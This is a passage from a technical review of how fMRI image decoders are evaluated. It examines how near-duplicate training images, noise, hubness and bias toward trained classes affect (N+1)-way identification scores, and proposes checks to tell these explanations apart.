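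Φ(d/2s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. Cosine similarity picks the same winner as distance if y and t have the same length.

Several near-duplicates are harder to beat than one. If K of them all lie at distance d from the test item and from each other, and the noise is equally large in every direction, the hit rate is

∫ φ(x − d/(√2 s)) Φ(x)^K dx, taken over all values of x.

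This is the earlier Gaussian model of pool size, with K rivals and an advantage of d/(√2 s) for the true item.

| Distance d | Hit rate with one near-duplicate | Hit rate with five |
|---|---|---|
| 4s | 98% | 92% |
| 2s | 84% | 59% |
| s | 69% | 35% |
| 0.2s | 54% | 20% |

With K near-duplicates, the hit rate approaches 1/(K + 1) as d approaches zero, which is 50% for one near-duplicate and 17% for five. With an exact copy, the hit rate is 0% because a tie counts as a miss.

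Even a very good decoder can score poorly when the pool contains near-duplicates. Suppose that all the other photographs in the pool of 8,860 lie at least 10s from the test photograph. The chance that any of them matches the decoder's output better than the test photograph does is below 0.3%, so the decoder would score above 99%. Adding one near-duplicate at 0.2s from each test photograph lowers the score to about 54%, although the decoder recovers exactly as much as before.

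Noise alone can't bring the score near 0% if each test item has only one or two near-duplicates. To bring the hit rate down to 1%, each test photograph would need about 99 training photographs that the decoder can't tell from it. A cluster of 221 photographs is large enough for that, but only if noise keeps the decoder from telling much of the cluster apart. Such a decoder has recovered little more than the category.

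The odds change if regression pulls the prediction towards t. If the average prediction lies a fraction b of the way from y to t, the test item is chosen with probability Φ((0.5 − b)d/s). For d = s, this is 58% when b is 0.3 and 42% when b is 0.7. For d = 4s, these become 79% and 21%. A greater distance therefore helps a decoder whose main problem is noise, but it hurts one that mostly recalls training items, because noise is then less likely to move its prediction back towards the true item.

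### How resemblance raises other scores

A decoder that returns a stored vector always fails (N+1)-way identification, but it can score well on looser measures if the stored photograph resembles the new one. If both show a giraffe at a waterhole, the generator can produce a convincing picture of the right animal in the right setting, perhaps even in the right pose. The pairwise score will also be high, because most of the other test photographs show something quite different.

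The (N+1)-way test can detect that a decoder is returning stored training items, but it doesn't measure how much information the decoder has recovered from the brain recording. A decoder needs about 5.3 bits to pick the right one of 40 equal clusters, and up to 13.1 bits to pick the closest of 8,859 training photographs. If both decoders return a stored vector, both score 0%, although the one that picks the closest photograph has recovered more than twice as much information and would produce much better pictures. A tester can tell them apart by measuring how similar the training item each decoder returns is to the test item.

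Resemblance can help a decoder even when the training and test items belong to different categories. In *MOSAIC*, Lahner, Deb and colleagues combined eight collections of fMRI recordings and trained linear decoders on different selections of images. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true DreamSim features. They concluded that the best selection is the one most likely to contain images similar to the test set. Decoders trained on closely related images usually did badly, but a few did unusually well on artificial test images. The training selection for one of these included a cluster of zebra images, which probably helped the decoder with black-and-white spiral gratings.

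In one unusual design, resemblance could even produce undeserved hits in (N+1)-way identification. Shirakawa and colleagues describe a study of macaque recordings in which every test image came from the average features of a training category. A decoder that recovers only the category tends to predict that average. Its prediction would then be closer to the test image than to any single training image, so it would score highly without any information beyond the category. The macaque researchers addressed the problem by redesigning their split. A weaker form of this effect probably occurs elsewhere, since a typical giraffe photograph is closer to the average giraffe than an unusual one is.

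### Clusters and close matches in the Natural Scenes Dataset

Shirakawa and colleagues checked in two ways whether the training and test photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset resemble each other. First, they averaged the CLIP text features of each photograph's five captions and mapped the results with UMAP, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The map had about 40 clusters, each describable in a single word, such as "airplane", and the training and test photographs overlapped heavily on it.

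They then used DreamSim to find the five training photographs most similar to each test photograph. In the examples they present, the matches are close in layout and composition as well as subject. This is more direct evidence of near-duplicates than the map, because it comes from comparing the pictures instead of their captions. But the examples don't show how many test photographs have a match close enough for the decoder's noise to matter.

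In the same two analyses, Deeprecon's map had less overlap, and even the most similar training images differed substantially from the test images. The separation of categories is an obvious reason. The size of the training set may also contribute, since the closest of 8,859 photographs will usually be more similar to a test photograph than the closest of 1,200. To measure this effect, a tester could draw 1,200 training photographs at random from the Natural Scenes Dataset and repeat the search.

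The evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of clusters. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and Shirakawa and colleagues used settings recommended for finding clusters. The default settings produced a similar map, so the settings probably don't explain the groups. For later analyses, they divided the map with k-means, which sorts points into as many groups as the user requests, and they chose 40 after looking at the map.

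Khajehnejad and colleagues avoided one of these weaknesses by applying k-means directly to CLIP image features and using a two-dimensional map only for display. They also found recognisable groups, such as tennis and trains, but they too had set the number of clusters to 40, and their images came from seven datasets. Their result therefore supports the existence of groups, but not that there are 40 of them.

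COCO's own labels divide its photographs into 12 broad categories, which contain 80 narrower ones. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use the 12 broad categories in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. With groups of equal size, category-only chance would be 0.14% for 12 groups, 0.45% for 40 and 0.9% for 80. Kim and colleagues also point out that a cluster doesn't contain every photograph of its subject, because an animal may appear in a photograph without being the main subject. Photographs outside a test photograph's cluster can therefore closely resemble it.

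Whether two photographs are near-duplicates also depends on the feature space. Photographs with almost the same caption may be near-duplicates in CLIP text features but not in VGG19 features. This may be one reason VGG19 features scored much better in the 8,860-way experiment. VGG19's moderate score shows that resemblance between the photographs doesn't make the test impossible on this dataset.

Researchers still use the standard split. *Neurons++* (2026), for example, trains on each participant's own photographs and tests on the 1,000 shared photographs.

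### Film frames, textures and combined datasets

Films can create many near-duplicates because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Shirakawa and colleagues examined the films from a 2011 study by Nishimoto and colleagues, which identified film clips from brain activity. They searched the training films for the frames closest, by Euclidean distance, to the first and last frames of each of 48 test scenes. For 37 scenes they found nearly identical frames, probably because the training-test split had separated adjacent parts of the same footage. The motion features used in the 2011 study showed no unusual clustering in a preliminary check. The overlap is more worrying for later studies that use the same films with other features.

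Textures raise a similar problem. Shirakawa and colleagues mention an EEG study that used 191 patches from 21 natural textures and tested on one patch at a time while training on the rest. On average, this leaves about eight patches of the same texture in the training set. If a decoder always recognised the texture but couldn't tell its patches apart, its (N+1)-way hit rate would be about 1/9, or 11%.

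Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Can neurons speak?*, compared decoding of held-out film frames with decoding of held-out photographs. They used the Allen Brain Observatory's public recordings of individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice that watched a 30-second film of 900 frames. Their decoder predicts CLIP features from the neurons' activity, and a language model turns these features into a sentence. They scored each sentence by how similar its meaning was to a caption of the true frame, where 1 is the same meaning and 0 is no relation. For comparison, they scored unrelated sentences.

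| Held-out material | Score of decoded sentences | Score of unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered frames | 0.426 | 0.007 |
| A block of 200 frames from the middle | 0.367 | 0.020 |
| The last 700 frames | 0.170 | 0.062 |
| 18 photographs | 0.282 | 0.087 |

A scattered test frame often has training frames a thirtieth of a second before and after it, while the middle of the test block is more than three seconds from any training frame. Scores were highest next to the training frames and fell gradually with distance from them. This pattern would be expected if resemblance to training frames raised the scores, although the decoder tested on the last 700 frames had only 200 training frames, which may also have lowered its scores.

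Unrelated sentences are a lenient comparison. In another analysis, Marin-Llobet and colleagues put the score of a random caption at about 0.28. By that standard, the block still shows some success, but the last 700 frames show none. For the photographs, the researchers compared each decoded sentence with the caption of another held-out photograph, and the average score was 0.222. The true caption scored only 0.060 higher, though the difference was statistically significant over 50 trials. The photographs are different material, so resemblance may not explain the whole difference between them and the film. Still, a tester who used only scattered frames would have judged the decoder much more favourably.

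Merging datasets can place exact copies of an item in both the training and test sets, and each such copy would guarantee a miss in (N+1)-way identification. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) combines four datasets, reports that some of the COCO images were also test images in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and moves these images to the test set. Lahner and colleagues found 1,032 images or videos that were training items in one of their eight datasets and test items in another.

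### Overlap with pretraining data

The candidate pool contains the items used to fit the decoder, but not the pictures used to train CLIP or the image generator. Those pictures probably include COCO. If either network had been trained on a test photograph, the score would not show it.

CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so it may represent a photograph from its own training data more distinctively than a new one. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, this probably doesn't favour either the training or the test photographs, because both come from COCO. But it could make all the photographs easier to tell apart, and the score might then not carry over to pictures that CLIP wasn't trained on.

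A generator that has memorised a photograph could reproduce details that the decoder never recovered. This would affect the finished picture and any score based on it, but not (N+1)-way identification, which uses the decoder's predictions before the generator runs.

Researchers can reduce the overlap by testing with synthetic images. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) scanned the eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset as they viewed 284 synthetic images, including textures, line drawings and words (*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*). Such images are much less likely to have copies in CLIP's training data. However, later networks may be trained on published images, so a lasting test needs some images that stay private.

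### Removing near-duplicates

A tester can remove near-duplicates of the test items from the training set and refit the decoder. Removing them only from the candidate pool would hide the decoder's recall of training items. In the earlier worked example, deleting training item A from the pool without refitting decoder 2 would turn that decoder's miss into a hit, even though its prediction would still be almost a copy of A.

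After resolving the exact copies, Lahner and colleagues deleted every training item whose DreamSim similarity to a test item exceeded 0.8196. This threshold was the average similarity between the first and last frames of 1,102 three-second videos without cuts. They removed 1,186 training items (less than 1%) that were too similar to 622 test items (about 3%). These totals cover all eight datasets, so they don't show how common near-duplicates are in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

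The threshold is a compromise, and Lahner and colleagues say the right level of similarity is partly subjective and depends on the research question. Because the threshold is an average, many of the videos must have first and last frames less similar than that. The filter therefore keeps some pairs of images that could come from the same scene. Khajehnejad and colleagues used this filtered split, so at least the closest matches cannot explain their retrieval scores.

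In four datasets based on the THINGS image collection, *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* removed every training image whose category was also in the test set. This concept hold-out tests whether the decoder can handle a new kind of item, not just a new item of a familiar kind.

Shirakawa and colleagues recommend checking for similar items and redesigning the split if necessary, but they ran the 8,860-way test only on the standard split. Repeating it with near-duplicates removed from the training set would show how many of the misses those near-duplicates caused. Because this also leaves less training data, the tester would need to compare the result with that of a decoder trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

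### Other ways to score near-duplicates

In (N+1)-way identification, a tester could reasonably keep near-duplicates and count a prediction as correct if the top-ranked candidate is the true item or a training item within a chosen similarity threshold of it. But a decoder that returns a stored near-duplicate would then be marked correct, so the test would no longer separate recall from generalisation. The chance level would also rise to (m + 1)/(N + 1), where m is the number of training items within the threshold.

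Kim and colleagues relaxed the scoring of reconstructed pictures in a similar way, using categories instead of a similarity threshold. Their strict score requires the right kind of object, such as a zebra, while their relaxed score accepts any object from the same broad category, such as another animal. When all categories were present in training, Brain-Diffuser scored 33% on the strict measure and 58% on the relaxed one. A tester could likewise report both strict and relaxed (N+1)-way scores to show how much of the success depends on the looser rule.

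Ranks also reduce the effect of near-duplicates, since five of them can push the true item down by at most five places. For scattered film frames, Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the true frame had a median rank of 14 and was in the top ten 38.8% of the time. Their chance levels, a median rank of 450 and a top-ten rate of 1.1%, imply that all 900 frames were candidates, including those used in training. Fourteen frames last about half a second, so many of the errors may be neighbouring frames.

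Most other studies that report ranks leave out the training items. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), for example, gives the mean rank and the first-place rate among 515 held-out images. Even with the training items included, a good rank doesn't rule out recall, because if a decoder returns a stored near-duplicate of the true item, the near-duplicate ranks first and the true item may well rank second.

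The tester can learn more by grouping test items by their distance to the nearest training item and reporting the hit rate for each group. If noise and near-duplicates cause the misses, the hit rate should rise with distance, as Φ(d/2s) does. If the decoder mainly recalls training items, the hit rate should stay near zero or fall. The hit rate could also rise at first and then fall, because the training vectors may not span enough of the features of very distant items.

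Like the film results, work by Gifford and colleagues used distance from the training data. They found that this distance predicted how badly models of the brain failed on their synthetic images. The same analysis has been proposed for (N+1)-way identification but not yet carried out.

A tester could also include near-duplicates in the experiment. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) describes recordings of one person viewing 31 pairs of very similar images, such as two lighthouses. The researchers collected these recordings for future tests of fine discrimination and have not yet analysed them separately. They trained their model on both images of each pair, so a tester would need to refit it with one image from each pair left out. The model's output for each left-out image would then have to match that image more closely than it matches the other image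 in the pair.

Guessing would be right for about half of the pairs, so a decoder would need at least 21 correct choices out of 31 to beat chance at the 5% level. If the images in each pair were one standard deviation of noise apart, a decoder with no bias towards its training items would get about 21 right on average, but it would get fewer than 21 more than a third of the time. A convincing test of fine discrimination would therefore need more pairs or less noisy recordings.

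## Can a near-zero score have other causes than recall?

A near-zero score means that some training item almost always matches the prediction better than the true item does. Shirakawa and colleagues take this as evidence that the CLIP decoder mainly sorts pictures into familiar categories. But noisy recordings, predictions that shrink towards the average, and scores that favour training items can also produce a near-zero score, even if the decoder has recovered something distinctive about the new item.

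### Noise in the recordings

A decoder scores near zero if the recordings contain no information, and noise that leaves some information can lower the score almost as much. By the Gaussian conversion between pool sizes, a pairwise accuracy of 75% corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.3% in a pool of 8,860, or about three hits.

Two results suggest that noise was not the main cause in the 8,860-way experiment. VGG19 features scored moderately well on the same person's recordings, so those recordings can be used to tell individual photographs apart. Ciferri and colleagues' ridge regression, which predicted a shorter CLIP vector, picked the right photograph out of 982 in 15.8% of attempts. Noise could still have contributed, because the larger CLIP arrays may contain details that are harder to decode.

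Noise also has an indirect effect. It pulls regression's predictions towards the average item, which favours some candidates over others.

### Shrinkage and hubs

In a space with many dimensions, a few items tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, study these items, called hubs, by counting how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009) shows that these counts become more uneven as the number of dimensions grows, and that this is an inherent property of high-dimensional spaces. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, also describe antihubs, which are rarely or never the nearest neighbour of another item. If a test photograph is an antihub, even a fairly good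 prediction may fail to identify it.

Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, explain why regression makes the problem worse. Let x be a prediction, and suppose that predictions vary around zero. For a fixed candidate y, the average squared distance is

E|x − y|² = E|x|² + |y|².

The first term is the same for every candidate, so candidates near the centre are closer on average to every prediction. This effect is stronger when the predictions spread less widely. Suppose the entries of the candidates have standard deviation s, those of the predictions have standard deviation r, and the squared lengths of two candidates differ by g standard deviations. In many dimensions, the shorter candidate is then closer to an unrelated prediction with probability about Φ(gs/2r). For g = 2, this is 84% if the predictions spread as widely as the candidates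 and 98% if they spread half as widely.

Shigeto and colleagues prove that ridge regression shrinks its predictions, in the sense that the fitted predictions never vary more in their most variable direction than the true vectors do in theirs. This holds even without a penalty on the weights, so reducing the penalty does not fully solve the problem. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) applies the same reasoning to a neural network.

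As a remedy, Shigeto and colleagues reverse the regression. Their model predicts the signal from each candidate target, rather than the target from the signal, and picks the candidate whose predicted signal is closest to the actual one. This raised first-place accuracy from 13.8% to 87.6% on artificial data, and from 0.3% to 36.6% when matching French words to English translations. A score can therefore be near zero even when the data contain a good deal of usable information.

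Reversing the regression also changes the fitted model, so hubs may not explain the whole gain. In another test, Shigeto and colleagues kept the original French-to-English mapping and adjusted only the distances to make neighbour relations more symmetrical. This raised first-place accuracy from 0.3% to 3.5%, a gain that must come from the scoring because the mapping did not change. In brain decoding, the reversed approach means predicting brain activity from each picture's features, as Kay and colleagues did.

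These experiments used Euclidean distance, whereas Shirakawa and colleagues used correlation, which ignores overall length. Shrinkage towards zero would not affect their ranking, but shrinkage towards the average item could. Suppose that the average item is (2, 0, 0), the test item is (2, 1, 0) and a training item near the average is (2, 0.2, 0.1). The decoder detects the right deviation from the average but shrinks it to 30%, so it predicts (2, 0.3, 0). The prediction's cosine similarity is 0.95 with the test item and 0.998 with the training item, so the training item ranks first. It also ranks first by correlation. If the tester subtracts the average item from all three vectors before comparing them, the similarities become 1 and 0.89, and the test item ranks first.

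Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, found hubs with cosine similarity too. They trained a linear map from English to Italian word vectors on 5,000 translation pairs and tested it on 1,500 new words, with 200,000 Italian words as candidates. When they searched with the true Italian vectors, each candidate was among the 20 nearest neighbours of at most 11 test words. When they searched with the predicted vectors, at least one candidate was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 40 or more. Words closer to the average test vector tended to be stronger hubs.

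Recall probably does not explain these hubs. The training pairs came from the most frequent words, while the strongest hubs were mostly rare strings, such as the date "11/09/2002". Penalising large weights did not help much, so Dinu and colleagues concluded that the map was not simply placing everything near its training vectors.

They reduced the problem by reversing the search. For each candidate, they ranked all the predictions by similarity, then matched each prediction to the candidate in whose ranking it placed highest. This raised translation accuracy from 30.3% to 37.7% without changing the map. The method suits (N+1)-way identification less well, because there are about nine training photographs for every test prediction. Some prediction comes first in each photograph's ranking, so many photographs would tie for the same prediction. A simpler adjustment is to subtract from each candidate's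 score its average similarity to the predictions for other test items.

### Trained and untrained classes in one pool

The closest precedent for (N+1)-way identification comes from image classification. In zero-shot learning, a model learns from photographs of some classes and then has to recognise others from descriptions, such as lists of attributes ("striped", "has hooves"). In almost all studies until 2016, the model could choose only among the untrained classes. In generalised zero-shot learning, it can also choose the trained classes.

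Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) measured how much this matters in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, using two collections of photographs. Animals with Attributes (AwA) has 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and they left 10 kinds out of training. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they left out 50 species. The table shows how often five methods correctly classified photographs from the classes left out of training.

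| Method | AwA, 10 untrained classes in pool | AwA, all 50 in pool | CUB, 50 untrained classes in pool | CUB, all 200 in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1% | 2.4% | 38.8% | 4.0% |
| IAP | 56.3% | 1.7% | 36.5% | 1.0% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 35.8% | 1.8% |
| SynC, one-versus-other | 70.1% | 0.3% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| SynC, structured | 73.4% | 0.4% | 54.4% | 13.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |

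The larger pool cannot account for these drops. The Gaussian conversion would predict a fall from 73.4% to roughly 50% on AwA, but the actual score was 0.4%, which is below chance. Accuracy on the trained classes hardly changed, and for the structured version of SynC it stayed at 81.0% on AwA. Chao and colleagues attribute the bias to training, because the classifiers for trained classes are never given examples of the untrained classes they should reject.

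ConSE is especially relevant to brain decoding because it predicts a weighted average of the trained classes' vectors, much as ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of training vectors. Its predictions identified the right animal among ten untrained ones 63.7% of the time. A blend of training vectors can therefore carry information about a new item even when it is closer to some of those vectors than to the new item's own.

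### Subtracting a constant from the trained classes

Chao and colleagues corrected the bias by subtracting the same constant, γ, from the score of every trained class. If f_c(x) is the score of class c for photograph x, the model chooses the class with the highest value of

f_c(x) − γ·1[c is a trained class].

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary rule. A very large γ excludes the trained classes, and a very negative one excludes the untrained classes. Values in between trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other. Plotting the two accuracies against each other for all values of γ gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well a model classifies both groups.

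The areas show how much of the failure this bias caused. The structured version of SynC could reach at most 73.4% on AwA's untrained classes and 81.0% on its trained ones. If a single constant achieved both, the area would be 0.734 × 0.810, or about 0.59. With models tuned for accuracy, the measured area was 0.551. On CUB, the limit was about 0.40 and the measured area was 0.356. On both datasets, the correction recovered about nine tenths of the maximum area. The model already had the information to identify the untrained classes, but it ranked the trained classes above them.

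The choice of class descriptions also limited performance. When Chao and colleagues replaced CUB's attribute lists with averages of image features from each class, the area for another version of SynC rose from 0.34 to 0.54. Classifiers trained on photographs from all 200 species reached 0.59.

### Later work on the bias

Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, tested the correction on eight methods. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on untrained classes (u) and trained classes (s), 2us/(u + s), which is low if either accuracy is low. The correction raised the average score from 28.5 to 41.1 on CUB and from 28.2 to 56.7 on AwA2, a newer collection of photographs of the same 50 animals. For ridge regression from images to attributes, the score on AwA2 rose from 8.3 to 47.3.

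The researchers chose the constant without using the test classes. They treated some training classes as new, tested the model on these and on held-back photographs from the remaining classes, and took the constant that worked best. They then retrained the model on all the training classes.

Le Cacheux and colleagues also explain why trained classes score higher. The model's errors on a new class depend heavily on which classes were in the training set, whereas a trained class is always in that set. A stronger penalty on the weights can reduce errors on new classes, but it mostly increases errors on trained ones. The penalty that works best on new classes alone may therefore be too strong when the pool also contains trained classes.

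Their work also found a flaw in the older AwA results. The network that supplied the image features had already been trained on ImageNet to recognise some of the animals in the supposedly untrained classes. On AwA2, ridge regression correctly identified 68.2% of photographs from untrained classes with the older split, and 49.7% with a split that avoided this overlap. The accuracies of up to 73.4% in Chao and colleagues' study may therefore be too high, but the overlap cannot explain why they fell so sharply when the trained classes were added to the pool.

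Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2017), in *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification*, changed the training instead. They generated 500 artificial feature vectors for each class from its attributes and trained an ordinary classifier on all classes. With all 50 animals in the pool, the classifier identified 32.3% of the photographs from untrained classes, compared with at most 9.5% for the methods in the table. This was still far below the 77.1% it identified when the pool excluded the trained classes. Bucher and colleagues partly blame the resemblance between classes, since standard methods could not tell the untrained zebra from the trained horse.

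Thong and Snoek (2020), in *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning*, found that the average similarity between the vectors of trained and untrained classes was 1.6 times as high for a collection of flowers as for a collection of scenes. They still considered the bias an open problem, even for classifiers trained on generated features.

### From classes to single items

In both tests, a model compares candidates from its training data with new ones, and this comparison can fail even when the model distinguishes the new candidates well from one another. So in this test too, a model may score a training candidate above a new one for reasons other than recall.

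The correction is harder to apply here. The standard (N+1)-way pool contains only one new item, so a large enough constant makes that item win every time, even if the decoder's output is random. The tester therefore has to put all the test items in the pool. As the constant grows, the test then becomes test-only identification.

A single constant is also a less precise correction for items than for classes. In ridge regression, a training item's advantage depends on its weight in the prediction, so a few of the 8,859 training photographs may have a large advantage while most have almost none. The same constant therefore corrects some too little and others too much. Some training photographs may also rank first because they are near-duplicates of the test photograph, and no constant can fix this without also penalising correct matches.

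The new items also differ in how new they are. AwA tests on classes of animal that are absent from training, while the test photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset show familiar kinds of thing. Recalling the category can therefore help with a new photograph in a way that it cannot help with a new class.

### Five checks that separate the explanations

No single check rules out every alternative, but the explanations predict different patterns of results.

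| Check | Recall of single training items predicts | A rival explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify training items from fresh recordings | Mostly hits | Noise or hubs: few hits |
| Compare predictions from repeated recordings of the same test item | Predictions agree, and averaging adds no hits | Noise: predictions disagree, and averaging adds hits |
| Run test-only identification on the same predictions | No better than looking up the closest stored item | Bias towards training items: clearly better than the lookup |
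| Count how often each training item wins | Many winners, each similar to the test items it beats | Hubs: a few winners, which beat unrelated test items |
| Subtract a constant from the training items' scores | New items gain hits only if the training items they resemble lose them | Bias towards training items: new items gain hits and most training items keep theirs |

For the first check, the tester holds back one of the three recordings of each training photograph and refits the decoder on the others. The tester then runs the decoder on the held-back recordings, which are new to it although the photographs are not. A high hit rate is evidence against noise and hubs, but it does not separate recall from bias, since both predict a high rate. A low hit rate does not rule out recall of categories, because a decoder that predicts the average giraffe cannot identify a particular training giraffe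 either.

The second check measures how reliable the signal is. The tester predicts a vector from each recording of a test photograph separately, subtracts the average prediction over all photographs, and correlates the results. If the correlation between two single recordings is r, the expected correlation between two averages of n recordings is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For r = 0.2 and n = 3, this is 0.43, so more than half of the variation in the averaged predictions would still be noise. If the correlation is high but the same wrong training photograph keeps ranking first, noise is not the cause of the near-zero score.

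Test-only identification needs a baseline because recall alone can succeed at it, as decoder 2's near-copy of training item A did in the earlier worked example. The tester gets this baseline by replacing each prediction with the vector of its top-ranked training item and repeating the test. The incorrect candidates should come from the true item's category. If the original predictions do clearly better than the replacements, they contain information that those training items do not.

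The simplest check is to count how often each training photograph wins, because this needs only the existing rankings. If 982 misses fell at random on 8,859 training photographs, few photographs would win more than two or three times. Shigeto and colleagues summarise such counts by their skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Random misses would give a skewness of about 3 here, because most training photographs never win, so only a much higher value points to hubs. The winners' subjects can help distinguish hubs from a decoder that has collapsed onto 40 category averages. Such a decoder could produce 40 winners with about 25 wins each, but each would beat only test photographs from its own category. A hub in the usual sense would beat test photographs from many categories, such as giraffes, buses and pizzas.

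The score correction is most informative when the tester applies it to a test item and the training item that beat it. In the worked example, decoder 2's prediction for T was more similar to A than to T by 0.22. Suppose the same decoder predicts A exactly from a fresh recording of A. That prediction is more similar to A than to T by 0.29. A constant between 0.22 and 0.29 would then identify both items correctly. If the decoder instead returned a copy of A for both recordings, no constant would work, because the two predictions would be the same. Identifying both items correctly is not conclusive, since the decoder might only have detected that T's recording was unfamiliar, so this check works best together with same-category rivals.

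Shirakawa and colleagues reported only part of this sequence. They ran pairwise test-only identification with rivals from the whole test set. They did this once with whole clusters held out of training, and once with a control training set of the same size in which clusters overlapped. They also found that the decoder identified the right cluster far more often when that cluster was in the training set, which is hard to explain by noise alone. They did not report results for training items from fresh recordings, the reliability of the predictions, the number of wins for each training photograph, or corrected scores. The Natural Scenes Dataset has repeated recordings of most photographs, so other researchers could run all of these checks without new scans.

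## What does an above-chance score show about new kinds of input?

An above-chance score shows at least that the decoder recovers some information about what the person saw. A higher score can show that it recovers information about the individual item, beyond its category. The strongest claim an above-chance score can support is that the decoder also works for categories absent from training.

On the standard split of the Natural Scenes Dataset, (N+1)-way identification can support only the two more modest claims. A score above nominal chance can support the first, and a score above category-only chance can support the second. VGG19's moderate scores are probably above category-only chance. Even a score of 100% would be no evidence about new categories, because the test photographs show familiar kinds of scene.

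If a tester withholds a whole category from training, a hit is good evidence that the decoder can handle a new category, but no evidence that it can tell members of that category apart. Suppose the tester removes every zebra photograph, refits the decoder and tests it on a zebra. The test photograph is then the only zebra in the pool, so a decoder that recovered only the category would pick it every time (m is zero in the earlier formula for category-only chance, 1/(m + 1)).

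### Withholding one cluster at a time

Shirakawa and colleagues ran a test of this kind with clusters of photographs as candidates instead of single photographs. They removed one of their 40 clusters at a time, such as the skiing photographs, from the training set and refitted the CLIP decoders. As a control, they trained on the same number of photographs without excluding the cluster. They then compared each prediction with each cluster's average features and selected the most similar cluster, so chance was 2.5%.

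Accuracy was much lower than in the control for every cluster, and often 0%. On the researchers' map of the clusters, many predictions were far from the correct cluster and inside another one. The control decoders were trained on equally few photographs, so a shortage of training data can't explain the difference.

Yet the same decoders often scored above the 50% chance level in pairwise identification. Suppose a decoder always mistakes skiing for surfing, and the photographs fall into 40 equal clusters. When the true photograph shows skiing, 1/40 of its rivals show surfing, and the decoder picks these over the true photograph. Another 1/40 show skiing, and the decoder picks the true photograph half the time. It always picks the true photograph over the remaining 38/40. Its pairwise score on skiing photographs is then 0.5/40 + 38/40, or about 96%, while its cluster identification score is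 0%.

A rate of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the predictions are systematically biased towards the trained clusters. But the pool contained 39 trained clusters and only one untrained cluster, so this could be the same bias towards trained candidates that occurs in generalised zero-shot learning. A tester could check by withholding several clusters at once and making the decoder choose only among those.

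### Repeating the reconstructions on Deeprecon

Shirakawa and colleagues' comparison of datasets also tests new categories, because Deeprecon's test categories are absent from its training set. StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser did much worse on Deeprecon than on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers trained new decoders on Deeprecon's own training set rather than applying the existing decoders to the new recordings. Both methods need captions for training, so the researchers first paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph.

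This comparison is weaker evidence about new categories than the cluster hold-out, which keeps the person, the scanner and the number of photographs the same. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye, so there is no candidate pool or chance level.

### Withholding every photograph of a concept

Kim and colleagues tested three decoders on four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each participant and each of COCO's 12 broad categories, such as animals, vehicles or food, they removed every training photograph that contained the category, trained the decoder on the rest, and tested it only on photographs that contained the category.

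They used COCO's human annotations instead of clusters to choose which photographs to remove. Clusters miss photographs with an animal only in the background, and the decoder could still learn about animals from these. Clusters also depend on a model's feature space, which may also be used to score the decoder. Annotations avoid both problems. Leaving photographs with background animals in the training set makes Shirakawa and colleagues' hold-out the more lenient of the two, so this leak can't explain why their decoders failed.

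The main measure was object recall, the strict score mentioned earlier. It is the share of reconstructed pictures in which an object detector finds the same type of object as in the original. The researchers counted only original photographs in which the detector found the object, so a perfect copy would always count as correct. They also reported the usual pairwise scores, for which chance is 50%.

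| Decoder | Recall, category in training | Recall, category withheld | Recall, withheld plus synthetic data | Pairwise (CLIP), category in training | Pairwise (CLIP), category withheld | Pairwise (CLIP), withheld plus synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% | 93.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 93.5% |

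MindEye2 lost 78% of its recall but only about 22% of its pairwise advantage over chance. A picture that lacks the animal but has the right layout and setting can still be closer to the original than a rival is.

Removing the animal photographs took away 1,934 of the first participant's 9,000 training photographs, so the decoder might have done worse simply because it had less data. To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the same number of photographs without animals and trained a version of MindEye2 on that person's recordings alone. Recall for animals barely changed, from 46.2% to 45.6%, which rules out that explanation. When they removed the animal photographs instead, recall fell to 1.5%, yet pairwise accuracy was still 71.8%.

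Recall has no fixed chance level, but the false-positive rate can serve as a baseline. With the category withheld, the single-person version of MindEye2 had an average recall of 8.7%. It produced the same types of object for only 1.2% of the photographs that did not contain them. The decoder therefore seems to retain some relevant information, though this may not be about the object itself. For example, an image generator may add a boat even if the decoder recovers only the sea.

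### Why do the losses differ?

Brain-IT, a newer decoder that trains on all eight participants together, lost only 37% of its recall, so it is too strong to claim that decoders of this kind generally fail on new categories. But the withheld category was new only in the target person's recordings. Brain-IT also trained on recordings from seven other people who had seen that category, and it used a larger part of the brain (about 40,000 voxels instead of 15,000).

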